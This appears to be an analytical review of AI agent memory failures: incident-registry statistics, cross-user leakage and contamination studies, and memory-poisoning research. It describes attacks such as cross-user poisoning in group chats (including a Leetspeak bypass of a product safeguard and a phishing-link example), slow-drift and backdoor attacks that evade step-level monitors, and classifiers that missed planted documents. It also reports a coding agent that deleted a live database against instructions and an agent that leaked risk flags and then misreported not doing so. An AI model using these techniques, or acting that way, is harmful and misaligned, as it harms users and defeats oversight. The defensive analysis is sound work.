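The best public collection of agent failures is the Agent Incident Registry (AIR). *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) describes the 487 records AIR held on 5 September 2026, which cover events disclosed since 2022. The team searched 17 kinds of source, including incident databases, security advisories, researchers' blogs, press reports and court records. They found 602 candidates and merged 115 duplicates, leaving 487 records.

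An event can enter AIR only if it involves something specific to agents, such as tool use, retrieval or delegated authority. This excludes events such as deepfakes and disputes about training data. Kumar and colleagues also had to open at least one source and copy a sentence from it that establishes the event. They set aside 52 leads because they couldn't find a source to open. The copied sentence shows that somebody made the claim, but they didn't repeat the attacks or check every detail. One person assigned or approved the original labels, and a second could see those labels while reviewing all the records, so we don't know how often two people would have agreed independently.

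AIR separates realised harm from demonstrated capability. If a researcher breaks into a real product but affects no real party, the record counts as a demonstration. The table shows how much this classification depends on how the event became public. In a responsible disclosure, someone reports a flaw to the vendor so the vendor can fix it.

| How the event became public | Records | With realised harm | Share |
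|---|---|---|---|
| Attack or attempt in the wild | 110 | 92 | 84% |
| Failure without an adversary | 92 | 87 | 95% |
| Responsible disclosure | 199 | 2 | 1% |
| Research demonstration | 86 | 3 | 3% |

More than half of AIR's records, 285 of 487, come from responsible disclosures and research demonstrations, and only five of those 285 involve realised harm. A failure that researchers often demonstrate can therefore appear in many records even if it has harmed hardly anyone. AIR is useful for finding out what can go wrong, but it is a poor guide to which failures are most common in practice.

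Leaks often need no attacker, but the 87 harmful failures without an adversary are too varied to support the claim about leakage. They include a case in which a coding agent on Replit reportedly deleted a company's live database after its user had repeatedly told it to change nothing, as well as failures of robots and other physical systems. Kumar and colleagues separately break down the 336 records in which a system built on generative AI took the action itself. Only 38 of these are failures without an adversary, and 34 of the 38 involve realised harm. Some may be memory leaks, but the category doesn't identify them.

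One of the two harmful responsible disclosures is definitely a leak, and it appears to be Lasso's retrieval of private code through Copilot.

Two labels in AIR look better suited to the question. One marks events that involved an agent's memory store, and the other is OWASP's category for memory and context poisoning, ASI06. Kumar and colleagues assign ASI06 when stored or retrievable context was corrupted and then affected what the agent did. They don't mention an attacker in this rule, so it could cover an accidental mix-up like the one at the hospital as well as deliberate poisoning.

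An agent that shows one customer another's accurate data hasn't corrupted anything, so disclosure alone falls outside ASI06. A count of the records in that category would miss much of the leakage between users. The label for memory stores could include both leaks and poisonings, so someone would still have to read each record to tell them apart.

The OWASP categories also overlap. Of the 451 records with at least one category, 350 have more than one. For 175 records, the categories come only from automatic rules. Kumar and colleagues say people can use the categories to find cases, but shouldn't use the totals to judge which risks are most common.

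They apply the same warning to everything in AIR, because they collected public disclosures and don't know how many agents were running or how often those agents worked properly. Enkrypt AI's *Agent Incident Registry*, the project's website, puts it more bluntly: "Counts track who publishes, not who gets attacked." Yet the same page says researchers can use AIR to turn a claim about what "accounts for most in-the-wild agent incidents" into a simple query. That query would give a share of AIR's records, which may differ a lot from the share of all incidents.

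A single publisher can noticeably change the totals. The largest source, Johann Rehberger's blog Embrace The Red, supplied 75 of the 336 records, over a fifth, and none of them involved a real victim. When Kumar and colleagues removed those records, the share with realised harm rose from 24% (81 of 336) to 31% (81 of 261). Without the blog, AIR would make agents look more harmful and less open to attack, even though the agents themselves would be the same.

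Kumar and colleagues also declare a conflict of interest. They work for Anaconda, which Enkrypt AI has joined.

Enkrypt AI sells guardrails and security tests for agents, so it benefits when customers believe that agents fail often. That is a reason to be cautious about which events the registry includes, though it gives the company no obvious motive to favour leaks over poisonings.

### Counting the ten product cases

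The ten product cases, from SpAIware to the AgentCore permissions, can be counted in four ways. The count can include every case or only those with realised harm, and leakage can mean disclosure alone or also include contamination. The four counts give only two results, because none of the ten is a documented case of contamination. The AgentCore permissions would have let one agent change another's memory, but they would also have let it read that memory, so the case counts as leakage under either definition.

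| Cases counted | Leakage | Poisoning |
|---|---|---|
| Realised harm only | 2 | 0 |
| All cases | 4 | 6 |
| Realised harm only, with the fault in agent memory | 0 | 0 |
| All cases, with the fault in agent memory | 1 | 5 |

The two leaks that caused actual harm are the ChatGPT titles and the private code in Copilot. The count of all leaks also includes Asana's server and the AgentCore permissions. The six poisonings include the attack through Gemini's search history, a borderline case because the agent hadn't written that history itself. An attacker could also have used the AgentCore permissions for poisoning. If that case counted as poisoning too, poisoning would have seven cases in the second row and six in the last.

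Leakage is therefore the most common failure among cases with real victims, but poisoning is more common once demonstrations are included. Leakage no longer comes first if the count excludes faults in ordinary software, which caused the leaks of chat titles and private code and the Asana case. The only remaining leak is then the AgentCore permissions, which have no known victim. The last two rows also exclude the attack through Gemini's search history because it too involved a fault in ordinary software.

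The claim is about agent memory, so the last two rows are the relevant ones, and they don't support it. There is a case for counting ordinary software faults too, because a leak harms a customer just as much when the fault is in a cache, and a company that offers an AI assistant has to secure all the software around it. But patching a caching library doesn't stop an agent from mixing up its users' notes.

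The result also depends on what counts as one case. Kumar and colleagues record each campaign once, however many victims or malicious files it involves. The table does the same, so the 31 companies that Microsoft found trying to plant recommendations count as one case. Counting attackers would favour poisoning, since listing each of these companies separately would raise its total from 6 to 36 in the second row. Leakage would gain if known victims were counted instead, because the Copilot leak, also one case, exposed code from 16,290 organisations.

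The numbers are so small that one new case could change a row. If someone reported losing money by following a planted recommendation, that would be the first realised harm from poisoning, and poisoning would lead the third row by one case to none.

### Why leaks and attacks reach the public differently

The law often requires companies to report leaks of personal data. EU data protection law, for example, generally gives a company 72 hours to tell the regulator about a breach. Leaks can also be obvious to the people who see them, as when ChatGPT users found strangers' chat titles in their sidebars. This helps explain why leaks make up all the realised harm in the table.

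Poisoning mostly becomes public through researchers, who earn recognition for new attacks and usually test them on their own accounts, so their many well-documented cases involve almost no victims. Criminals have no reason to publish their methods, and victims may never find out. If a poisoned assistant recommends an overpriced supplier, the user sees an ordinary recommendation, and the company behind the assistant may have no duty to disclose the attack. The count of zero realised poisoning cases could therefore mean that such attacks are rare or that nobody notices them.

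Contamination without an attacker is probably the hardest failure to find in public records. If anyone noticed an error like the hospital agent's wrong count, it would look like an ordinary mistake by the model. To find the real cause, someone would need to see which stored notes the agent had loaded.

Public reports rarely include that information. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) point out in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* that existing reporting relies largely on public data and leaves out sensitive material, such as an agent's reasoning or browser history. If contamination counts as leakage, leakage between users could be the most common memory failure in products that several people share, and the incident databases still wouldn't show it.

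Classifying the existing reports more carefully can't reveal incidents that nobody reported. MIT's AI Incident Tracker uses a language model to classify reports that members of the public and experts voluntarily submit to the AI Incident Database. MIT warns that these reports vary in quality and detail.

According to Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026), a coalition of more than 120 organisations, including Nvidia and Cisco, has proposed a framework under which participating companies would disclose certain agent failures and keep detailed records of them. This may improve the information available on memory failures, since the records could show which memories an agent had used. But Axios describes the framework as a way to report cyber incidents, so it may not cover an agent that gives a wrong answer because of a colleague's harmless note.

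Even complete reports would give only the number of failures. Sean McGregor, who launched the AI Incident Database, compares AI with aviation in Basu's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support*. People trust flying, he says, because the government collects accidents and knows how safe it is per mile. For agent memory, the equivalent calculation would be:

expected failures = opportunities for failure × probability of failure at each opportunity

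Poisoning can happen whenever an agent reads text that an attacker has planted, and contamination whenever it answers one person from a store that contains another person's notes. Experiments estimate how often these situations lead to failures, but nobody has published how often they arise in real use.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a hospital's agent has one memory for all its staff and answers 10,000 requests a month. If a colleague's note contaminates 1% of the answers, that makes 100 contaminated answers. If the agent also reads 20 planted documents that month and half of them lead to a harmful action, there are 10 successful poisonings. Contamination is ten times as common in this example, even though a planted document is fifty times as likely to cause a failure as a request is.

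If the hospital gave each staff member a separate memory and the separation worked, the 100 contaminated results would disappear, but the 10 poisonings might remain. The most common failure can therefore depend on whether users share a memory, even when two agents run the same model and face the same attackers.

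## Why does memory leak from one user to another?

When several people share an agent's memory, the agent can load anything it saved for one of them while serving another. Whether this causes a leak depends on how the agent searches the memory, how much context each entry keeps, and how well the model tells its users apart.

### A search that ignores who owns a note

Suppose two employees of a company, A and B, share an agent that keeps its notes in a vector store. A's note reads "The courier sends product samples to the Leeds laboratory". B's reads "Samples: Bristol office, second floor". B asks the agent where the courier should send the product samples.

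In this invented example, the system compares the query with both notes and finds a cosine similarity of 0.82 for A's note and 0.79 for B's own. A's note scores higher because it happens to use almost the same words as the question. An agent that retrieves only the best match will read A's note and send B's samples to Leeds. This is contamination, and if A's work with the laboratory was confidential, a reply that mentions Leeds is also disclosure.

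A developer can prevent this by filtering the notes by owner, but the filter has to run before the ranking.

| Order of steps | Notes the search compares | Best match | What the agent receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rank only | A's and B's | A's (0.82) | A's note |
| Filter, then rank | B's | B's (0.79) | B's note |
| Rank, then filter | A's and B's | A's (0.82), which the filter removes | Nothing |

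The last two rows correspond to these formulas, where top_k(q, M) means the k entries in memory M that are most similar to the query q:

filter first: top_k(q, {m ∈ M : owner(m) = B})

rank first: {m ∈ top_k(q, M) : owner(m) = B}

Both satisfy Lin and colleagues' rule for a leak-free read, because neither gives B a note that belongs to A. But if the system ranks first, B gets no answer even though the right one is in memory.

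Retrieving more notes helps only while the store is small. With k = 2, ranking first would also find B's note. But if twelve colleagues have notes that match the question better than B's does, a search for the best ten will again leave B with nothing. A developer who tests the agent with two or three accounts may never see this. One user can also affect another's results without either seeing the other's data, since anyone who saves many notes about samples makes B's harder to find.

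Filtering by owner also requires a reliable record of who the owner is. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) describe agents that act through an account shared by several people, and agents that serve several people without logging who each task was for. They raise this as an accountability problem, but it would also affect memory, because the agent could not reliably record whose note it was saving. *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* compares such memory to browser cookies and argues that leakage between sessions becomes the default unless labels on stored information are mandatory.

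### Conventions that lose their context

Filtering memory by owner doesn't help when the whole team is allowed to read an entry, because the agent may still apply the entry where it doesn't belong. For example, a user might ask the agent to round a cost to the nearest dollar "for documentation". The saved record may include both the rule and its purpose, but nothing marks the purpose as a limit on when to use the rule. When a colleague asks for an exact cost, the agent may round that too.

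*No Attacker Needed*, the study with the miscounted hospital patients, measured how often this happens. Yang and colleagues wrote 34 conventions that were reasonable for the user who introduced them but would give someone else a wrong result. They tested 25 on EHRAgent, the hospital agent, using two public datasets of patient records (11 on MIMIC-III and 14 on eICU), and the other nine in the simulated Slack workspace. The agent ran on GPT-4o in both environments.

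For each test, they compared the agent's behaviour with and without the first user's interaction in memory. If S is the memory before that interaction, then S⁺ = W(S, u, x, y, a) is the memory after the agent has saved it. A second user u′ then makes a request x′, and the agent answers it from each version:

(y⁻, a⁻) = f(u′, x′, R(S, u′, x′))

(y⁺, a⁺) = f(u′, x′, R(S⁺, u′, x′))

The two runs differ only in that one saved interaction. Yang and colleagues used only requests that the agent handled correctly with the clean memory, so they could count a changed result as an error. The contamination rate is the share of runs in which the result changed.

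They sorted the conventions into three types:

- In semantic contamination, the agent adopts someone else's meaning of a term. One user asked for the five most frequent lab tests and wanted microbiology cultures included. A later user who asked only for the five most frequent lab tests got a list that included cultures.
- In transformation contamination, the agent processes or presents a result in someone else's way. One user wanted the number of a patient's hospital visits reported only as "zero" or "nonzero". A later user asked for another patient's number of visits and got "nonzero" instead of 1.
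- In procedural contamination, the agent adopts someone else's method. One user wanted medical procedures ranked by how many different patients had them. The agent then used that ranking for a user who wanted to know how often each procedure took place.

The table gives contamination rates in per cent. The first number in each cell is the rate with unprotected memory, and the second is the rate when a sanitiser cleaned each entry before the agent saved it.

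| Type | MIMIC-III | eICU | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic | 59.3 → 28 | 88.9 → 63 | 83.3 → 0 |
| Transformation | 68.9 → 47 | 66.7 → 7 | 20.0 → 7 |
| Procedural | 44.4 → 41 | 63.6 → 50 | 66.7 → 7 |
| Overall | 59.6 → 41 | 70.7 → 33 | 57.4 → 6 |

Without protection, one colleague's harmless request changed the result in more than half of the runs in every dataset. The rate for transformations in Slack was low because most of those conventions concerned the format of a message, which rarely makes a message wrong, whereas rounding a number can easily make a database answer wrong.

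These rates measure what the model does once it has retrieved a colleague's convention, not how often contamination happens in a working hospital. Yang and colleagues wrote the conventions by hand and paired each with up to three later requests on a related subject. EHRAgent's memory held only five entries, including the misleading one, and the agent retrieved four of them for each request. A random choice would have included the misleading entry 80% of the time, and the researchers had deliberately made it similar to the request. A real memory bank would hold more entries to compete with any one convention, but it would probably also hold more conventions.

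The samples are also small. The overall rates match 59 of 99 runs on MIMIC-III, 87 of 123 on eICU and 31 of 54 in Slack. These runs cover only about 92 different pairs of requests, because the researchers ran each pair three times. They set the model's randomness to zero, so the repeats add little.

### Why stored code kept the problem alive

The sanitiser, which also used GPT-4o, rewrote each interaction before the agent saved it, keeping the general task and removing anything specific to the user, such as a local definition or a reporting format. If it couldn't produce a clean version, the agent was supposed to save nothing. This almost eliminated contamination in Slack, where the memory consists of messages, but contamination rates in the hospital data were still 41% and 33%.

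The difference came from the code that EHRAgent saves with each question. The sanitiser removed a convention from the question but often left it in the code, which the agent then used as an example for its next answer.

In one case, a user asked how much a patient's respiration had changed between the first and last readings, and said they wanted only the size of the change. EHRAgent wrote code that subtracted the lowest reading from the highest. The sanitiser deleted the remark about size but kept the code. When a later user asked the same question without the remark, the agent followed the saved code and answered 26 instead of −1.

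That code seems to have been wrong for the first user too, because the gap between the highest and lowest readings is not the same as the change from the first reading to the last. So the case also shows that shared memory can pass on an ordinary programming mistake. The sanitiser may have made the saved record more misleading in one respect, because it deleted the only remark showing that the code was written for an unusual question.

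Some conventions are easier to find in code than others. Rounding may be a single function call, and a special meaning of "recent" may be one condition in a database query. But a different way of counting can affect which tables the code joins, in what order, and what it adds up, so there may be no single line to remove. This fits the results for procedural contamination, which the sanitiser reduced least on both hospital datasets.

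The sanitiser almost eliminated transformation contamination on eICU (from 67% to 7%) but left much of it on MIMIC-III (from 69% to 47%). Yang and colleagues attribute this difference to the structure of the databases. MIMIC-III has 17 tables, and more than half of the queries have to join at least three. Writing such a query from scratch is hard, so the agent may have copied more of the saved code. They didn't test this explanation separately, for example by giving the agent the same question with and without the saved code.

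### Wrong answers that look normal

Contamination can make the agent return a wrong answer or no answer. With the unprotected memory, 98% of the failures on eICU were wrong answers, compared with 59% on MIMIC-III. In the other failures the agent returned no answer, often because the altered code didn't run, so the user at least knew something had gone wrong.

Multiplying these shares by the contamination rates shows that users would have been misled by a wrong answer in about 69% of all runs on eICU and 35% on MIMIC-III. With the sanitiser, the figures fall to roughly 28% and 24%. The rate was higher on eICU, the simpler database, because code containing another user's convention usually still ran there.

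GPT-4o dates from 2024, and a current model might behave differently. It might notice that a rounding rule was meant for one person's documents, but it might also follow saved examples more closely. Related work suggests that the problem isn't limited to this experiment. *When Routine Chats Turn Toxic* (2026) tests whether routine conversations can gradually distort what a personalised agent stores and make its later behaviour less safe. Its benchmark covers seven scenarios in two languages, and it reports that a defence which checks changes to memory worked with four models. However, it examines how an agent's stored picture of its own user goes wrong, so it doesn't replicate *No Attacker Needed*.

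### Models trained on one user at a time

A memory that records who said what helps only if the model uses the names. Most models learn from conversations with just three roles: the user, the assistant and the system, which gives standing instructions. Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents*, point out that a group conversation has to fit into the same format. The software typically puts everyone's messages into the single user role and adds each person's name as text. The model then has to work out from the text alone that two requests came from people with different rights.

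Training doesn't prepare a model to keep one user's information from another. A developer first trains the model to imitate good replies to a conversation, and then to produce replies that get a high score based on people's preferences. The score is a single number that doesn't separately represent what each user wants or which documents each user may see.

The researchers tested 26 models on tasks with several simulated users. In one task, the model guards a salary database. It should answer the personnel director's question about total pay and refuse an engineer who asks about planned pay cuts, even if someone falsely claims to have permission. The study reports that models violated privacy more often as conversations went on, which matters for memory because a shared history keeps growing.

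Reid and colleagues also name single-user training as a cause of leakage. They cite an experiment by Mireshghallah and colleagues in which models summarised meetings with several participants and leaked private information in about 40% of cases, despite explicit instructions to protect it.

These results show that models have trouble keeping users' information separate, but not that single-user training is the cause. Access control might be difficult for a language model however it was trained, since it has to apply a strict rule to loosely worded requests. A better test would be to train one model on group conversations and an otherwise identical model on single-user ones. The salary task also doesn't test memory from earlier sessions, since all the relevant information is in the conversation, although an agent that loads a shared memory faces much the same problem.

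Developers of memory systems, like developers of models, have assumed a single user. Yang, Lai and colleagues note in *GroupMemBench* that existing memory systems and their benchmarks are built around one user talking to one agent. A memory product can therefore do well on the usual tests without anyone having checked whether it mixes up two coworkers.

### Deliberate contamination in a group chat

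An attacker can exploit this confusion by joining the conversation. *MURMUR* (Patlan, Sheng and colleagues, 2025) calls this cross-user poisoning. In the paper, the attacker is an ordinary member of a group who can send messages to the agent but can't edit the history. The attack succeeds if the agent later carries out the attacker's instructions while serving someone else.

In their example, a member called Mallory asks the agent to add a link to all reminders, supposedly so that people can find more information. The agent agrees. When Dana later checks her reminder about a workshop, it contains Mallory's phishing link. Dana never asked for the link and may assume that the organisers added it.

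Patlan and colleagues tried this on two real products, Continua and ElizaOS, in their own Discord server with no outside users. Continua had a safeguard against instructions passing from one user to another, but the researchers got around it by having the assistant write in Leetspeak, a style that replaces letters with numbers. Continua then put the attacker's link into another user's reminder.

A larger test used airline booking, office work and Slack tasks from existing benchmarks, adapted so that several simulated users worked on them together. The table shows how often the attack succeeded when there was one attack and one ordinary task, with and without a filter from the security company Protect AI.

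| Model | No filter | With filter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 69.4% | 43.3% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 51.0% | 30.7% |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 18.8% | 6.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 84.9% | 56.3% |

Among the three OpenAI models, the attack succeeded more often on the larger ones, possibly because a model has to retain the attacker's rule and apply it correctly to a new task, which weaker models often fail to do. Although all four models date from 2025, this pattern gives little reason to expect greater capability alone to solve the problem.

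In a further test, five ordinary tasks ran alongside one attack. The attack affected at least one task in about 59% of Slack sessions, 61% of airline sessions and 86% of office sessions. In more than half of the affected sessions, it reached at least four of the five tasks. The test took place within a single group conversation, so it shows how far an instruction spreads among users but not whether it would last for weeks.

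The same models almost always resisted older prompt injections hidden in documents and tool outputs. Standard attacks from the AgentDojo benchmark succeeded at most 4% of the time. On the Slack tasks, Claude Sonnet 4 followed 1% of those injections and 98% of the cross-user attacks. The comparison somewhat favours the new attack, because AgentDojo's injections had been public since 2024 and developers had had time to train against them. But the new attack is also harder to defend against. An agent can learn to distrust instructions in a document, whereas in a group chat it's supposed to take instructions from everyone, so a filter that blocked every instruction from a colleague would make it useless.

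### Extracting other people's records

An attacker may want to read other users' entries rather than change their results. A search without an owner filter allows this. In the courier example, a user with no notes about samples would still receive A's notes, because the search returns the closest match it can find. The attacker has to guess what other people's notes are about, ask about those subjects, and get the agent to repeat what it retrieved. The ADAM attack automates the guessing.

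What an attacker could learn depends on what the agent saves. Yang and colleagues filled EHRAgent's memory with questions, many of which include a patient's number. In a real hospital, someone who extracted such questions could find out which patients a colleague had asked about and why, even without seeing the answers.

Filtering by owner before ranking would stop the search from returning these entries, but it wouldn't stop an attacker who plants an instruction for later. One of the example goals in *MURMUR* is to have the agent email the attacker the passport number of everyone who books a flight. The passport numbers may not be in memory when the attacker sends that instruction. Each traveller supplies theirs afterwards, for a legitimate booking, and the agent passes it on because another user told it to. Contamination can therefore lead to disclosure even if nobody retrieves another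 person's notes.

### A leakage test without memory

An agent can also reveal information to the wrong person during a single task. The AI safety institutes of Singapore and South Korea tested this in June 2026. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents*, by Baek, Noh and colleagues, describes 12 routine tasks with no attacker, such as preparing for a new employee's arrival, processing a refund or writing public help pages. Each institute built its own version of the tests and ran three models ten times on every task, for a total of 720 runs across both institutes.

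Between 15% and 58% of runs were fully correct and handled all the data safely, depending on the model, the set of tasks and the institute. An agent could do a task correctly and still fail to protect the data. In one task, a pushy customer asks about a delayed laptop and wants to know the supplier's identity and prices, which the agent is not allowed to reveal. In Singapore's runs, two of the three models met every requirement for doing the task correctly but never met all the requirements for protecting the data.

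In another run, the agent noted that it shouldn't tell a customer about the internal risk flags on their account. It then listed the flags in its reply and recorded that it hadn't revealed them.

The test did not involve persistent memory. The agents found the sensitive information in files, databases, emails and chat channels while they worked, and Baek and colleagues describe no notes carried over from earlier sessions. The results show that a model may misjudge what it is allowed to tell someone even when it has the right records for the task, but the test did not measure how often memory leaks.

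This makes real incidents harder to classify. If a support agent gives one customer another's address, it may have retrieved the wrong customer's note, or it may have looked up the address in a database for a good reason and then put it in the wrong email. The customers would see the same result either way, but only the first case is a failure of memory. Anyone counting leaks from customers' complaints alone could easily confuse the two.

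### When sharing is the purpose

A team may install a shared agent so that its members don't have to explain everything again. If one engineer has worked out how to restart a server, the agent should be able to help the next engineer do it. In *No Attacker Needed*, Yang and colleagues therefore count a transfer between users as a failure only when the agent reuses information outside its original context and the later user gets a worse result.

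Patlan and colleagues found some evidence for the benefits of sharing. When GPT-4.1 worked on two tasks at once in a shared conversation, it completed a slightly higher percentage of tasks than when it worked on one, and it needed fewer tool calls because it could reuse information it already had. With five tasks at once, it completed a lower percentage and needed more calls, apparently because the histories had become confusing.

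Separating users can also make an agent complete fewer tasks. Patlan and colleagues tried sorting users into groups by task, so that the agent saw only the messages from the relevant group. None of their attacks then succeeded, since the attacker was in a different group from the victims. But the agent completed only 67% of Slack tasks, down from 81%. The classifier that formed the groups sometimes made mistakes, which could cut people off from messages they needed. The agent completed slightly more office tasks than before.

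Whether a transfer is a failure can also depend on who had the authority to make the rule. In one of the Slack tests in *No Attacker Needed*, an earlier conversation established that the #general channel was only for official announcements. A later user asked the agent to post a survey in the channel with the most members, which was #general. The agent posted it in #random instead, where it would reach half as many people. Yang and colleagues count this as contamination, but if the workspace did reserve #general for announcements, a manager would probably say the agent was right.

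So some of the 57.4% in Slack could be correct behaviour in an organisation that had adopted those rules. This argument is much weaker for the hospital, where nobody had authorised User B to define "last year" for User C.

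## How quickly does a poisoned memory act, and who notices?

Suppose the purchasing agent opens Firm X's page on 1 March and saves the false claim about its boxes within a minute. Nobody asks about shipping until 12 April, when the agent recommends Firm X for the trade fair. It recommends the firm for several more orders, the last on 24 May. On 31 May, a bookkeeper wonders why boxes have become so expensive and finds the note in the agent's memory.

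This invented attack was fast or slow depending on which of four times one measures. The time to plant, from the agent's first contact with the text until the entry is in memory, is a minute. The delay before the first effect is six weeks. The duration, from the first effect to the last, is another six weeks. The time to discovery, counted from planting, is 13 weeks.

These times can vary separately. If the bookkeeper had read the agent's notes in March, she or he would have found the poisoned memory before it had any effect, and the company would have lost nothing.

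Planting a poisoned memory can be very quick. One document or email was enough in several experiments, and Microsoft found companies attempting to plant memories with a single click on a prepared link. Some attacks need more material. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes Memmorph, which uses three planted records to bias an agent's choice of tools. *MemoryGraft* (2025) plants false records of past tasks, about ten of them in its main test.

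A poisoned memory has no effect until someone makes a request that brings it up, so the delay depends mostly on the user. Researchers usually send that request right after the first session, so their experiments give little evidence of how many days the delay lasts in practice. They show that an entry can act in a later session, but not that it would still act after six weeks of ordinary use.

### Five failures compared

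The table compares memory poisoning with four other failures. "E" marks a cell, or part of one, based on evidence from an incident, a product test or an experiment. "R" marks one based on reasoning about how the failure works.

| Failure | Time to plant | Delay before first effect | Duration | Time to discovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory poisoning | One document, email or click in some attacks (E) | Until a relevant request in a later session (E); possibly weeks or months (R) | At least 20 simulated sessions (E); potentially until someone deletes the entry (R) | Probably long when the output looks ordinary (R) |
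| Direct prompt injection | One message (R) | Usually the next reply (R) | Usually until the conversation ends (R) | Short if the operator reads the conversation, which contains the attacker's message (R) |
| Indirect prompt injection | One page, email or document (E) | Usually the same task (E) | Usually until the session ends, unless the agent saves the text (R) | Short if the operator keeps a full record of the task (R) |
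| Malicious tool or plug-in | One installation (E) | The next prompt, in the attack on Claude Code (E) | Across restarts, in the same attack (E) | Depends on whether anyone inspects the code (R) |
| Cross-principal disclosure | Nothing to plant (R) | As soon as one user's request returns another's data (E) | Nine hours for ChatGPT payment data; possibly five weeks at Asana (E) | The same day at ChatGPT; about five weeks at Asana (E) |

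Real discovery times exist only for disclosure, and both come from bugs in ordinary software rather than in agent memory. They may also make disclosure look easier to notice than it is, because they leave out leaks that nobody has found. Still, leaks like the chat titles probably surface sooner than a bad recommendation, because the people who see them can tell that something is wrong.

The rows also overlap. In the attack on Claude Code, a malicious package planted the notes, so a company could find the package within an hour but miss the notes for months.

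### The chance of harm over several sessions

An attacker who relies on an ordinary injection usually gets one chance per planted text. A stored entry can get another chance whenever the user returns. In the earlier illustration, an agent retrieved a stored claim in 40% of relevant tasks and acted on 70% of the claims it retrieved. Once the claim is in memory, the chance of harm in a session with one relevant task is therefore

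0.40 × 0.70 = 0.28

The chance that a session passes without harm is 0.72. If sessions are independent, the chance of at least one harmful action in n sessions is

P(harm within n sessions) = 1 − 0.72ⁿ

This gives 48% after two sessions, 81% after five and 96% after ten. If the agent stores the claim only 95% of the time, the five-session figure falls to 77%. So an entry can be likely to succeed within a week even if it seems likely to fail in any one session.

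The calculation assumes that every session contains a relevant task. If only one in ten does, the chance falls to 2.8% per session and 13% over five sessions.

Real sessions aren't independent either, because the same entry is in memory each time. Suppose 28% of stored claims have wording that always works and the other 72% never work. The average chance of success per session is still 28%, but the chance of at least one success in five sessions is also 28%, because an entry that fails the first time will keep failing. Most real cases probably lie between this extreme and full independence.

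The results in *MemoryDojo* show how large the difference can be. With A-MEM, Yang and colleagues recorded attacks in 4.66% of later tasks, and each run had about 21 such tasks. If those tasks had been independent, the share of runs with at least one attack would have been about

1 − (1 − 0.0466)²¹ = 0.63

The actual share of affected runs was 31%, because the attacks were concentrated in relatively few runs. Treating the attacks as independent would have given twice the true number of affected runs and made each one look less badly affected than it was.

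The chance of harm can also change from one session to the next. Yang and colleagues distinguish persistence, in which the agent retrieves the original entry, from propagation, in which it writes the hostile text into new entries or existing harmless ones. Propagation can make later harm more likely, while a growing memory can make it less likely. The chance falls to zero if the user notices the first harmful action and deletes every copy of the claim.

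### Checks that look at one step

A researcher at the University of Regina and Hadis Karimipour of the University of Calgary studied how such attacks develop over time by examining 2,614 simulated attack trajectories, which are records of an agent's behaviour over several steps. The study appeared in the journal *IEEE Access*, according to the Russian news article *ИИ-агенты научились скрывать атаку в собственной памяти* (2026).

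The researchers examined four types of attack: chain poisoning, policy rewriting, backdoor triggering and slow drift. One of the researchers explains, in an account republished by Stuff South Africa, that slow drift and backdoor triggering could get past evaluations that looked only at individual steps. The agent's behaviour was hard to tell from normal until the effects appeared in later interactions.

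A simple example shows why slow drift causes trouble. Suppose an agent keeps a note of the largest order it may place without asking, which is £500. The figure then rises by 10% in each of eight sessions:

£500 × 1.1⁸ = £1,072

The limit more than doubles over eight modest changes. Comparing the latest note with the original shows the full increase, which is easy to miss when each session is compared only with the one before.

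A backdoor trigger is a cue, such as a particular subject or request, that activates a planted entry. Until the cue comes up, the agent may work correctly, so testers who examine its behaviour have nothing to find. In the account's example, an employee's notebook contains a note that one person's requests have already been approved. The employee can do several unrelated jobs properly before that person asks for something.

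In some attacks, the agent's behaviour looked more worrying at one stage and less worrying at the next, before the attack took effect. A security team that closes an alert once the agent seems to be behaving normally again could miss such an attack.

The researchers recommend judging the whole trajectory, which follows from how these attacks work. But the published account gives no detection rates, so it doesn't show how many more attacks a team would catch this way or how many false alarms it would get. The attacks were also simulated, so 2,614 is the number of test cases, not incidents.

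### When investigators blame the model

People who notice the harm may still look for its cause in the wrong place. Ahad, Hossain and colleagues (2026) studied this in *The Misattribution Gap*, using a simulated company where three agents prepare reports. One retrieves the company's policies, another summarises what they require, and the third writes the report. The agents share a vector store, and the system saves their outputs to it after each session.

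An outsider uploads one document that resembles an internal compliance policy. The document leads the agents to put customer or patient identifiers in reports where data protection rules forbid them. The researchers tested 70 such documents, 50 in finance and 20 in health care, alongside 90 genuine ones.

To isolate the document's effect, they ran the agents with and without it and compared how often the forbidden identifier appeared. For the 65 documents that met their criteria, the rate rose by 69 percentage points on average with the open-weight model GPT-OSS-20B. With four other models, it rose by between 51 and 64 points.

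The size of this harm depends a lot on how it is measured. A text search found the identifier in 19% of outputs, but adding a language model as a judge raised the figure to 88%. Ahad and colleagues explain that many outputs conveyed the identifier without using its exact name. They may be right, but most of the reported harm still depends on the language model's judgment.

They then tested 14 of the more effective documents on four models over 20 sessions. By session 5, the share of safe outputs had fallen to 19% of its starting level, and it was still 19% at session 20. In runs with a clean memory, the share rose slightly. The abstract describes the effect as "sustained indefinitely", but the measurements stop at session 20. The sessions took 55 hours of computing in total, so they also don't show whether a document would keep working through months of changes to a company's files.

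The researchers ran the documents and the agents' outputs through four safety classifiers, which are models trained to flag harmful text. Granite Guardian and AprielGuard detected nothing, even though AprielGuard was trained partly on memory poisoning. LlamaGuard 3 and WildGuard did better than the abstract suggests, flagging 20% and 30% of the final reports respectively. WildGuard also flagged 14% of the documents on upload. All four classifiers caught all ten examples of two older kinds of attack, so they were working.

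The classifiers checked only the finished report. For 59 of the 65 documents, GPT-OSS-20B cited the planted document in its written reasoning as the authority for including the identifier, so a person with access to that reasoning could often have found the document. In the other six cases, the agent followed the document without mentioning it.

Ahad and colleagues tested how investigators might assign blame by applying three automated methods to the logs of 64 failures, all caused by the document in memory.

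| How the method reads the log | Blamed memory | Blamed the model | Called the cause ambiguous |
|---|---|---|---|
| All at once | 32 | 32 | 0 |
| By binary search, halving the log repeatedly | 0 | 64 | 0 |
| Step by step | 0 | 0 | 64 |

The abstract reports that the attribution system "confidently blamed the model" in all 64 cases, but only one of the three methods did so. All three come from research on which agent caused a failure and when. Choosing between a faulty model and a poisoned memory is a different task, so their poor results don't show that a tool built for that task would fail.

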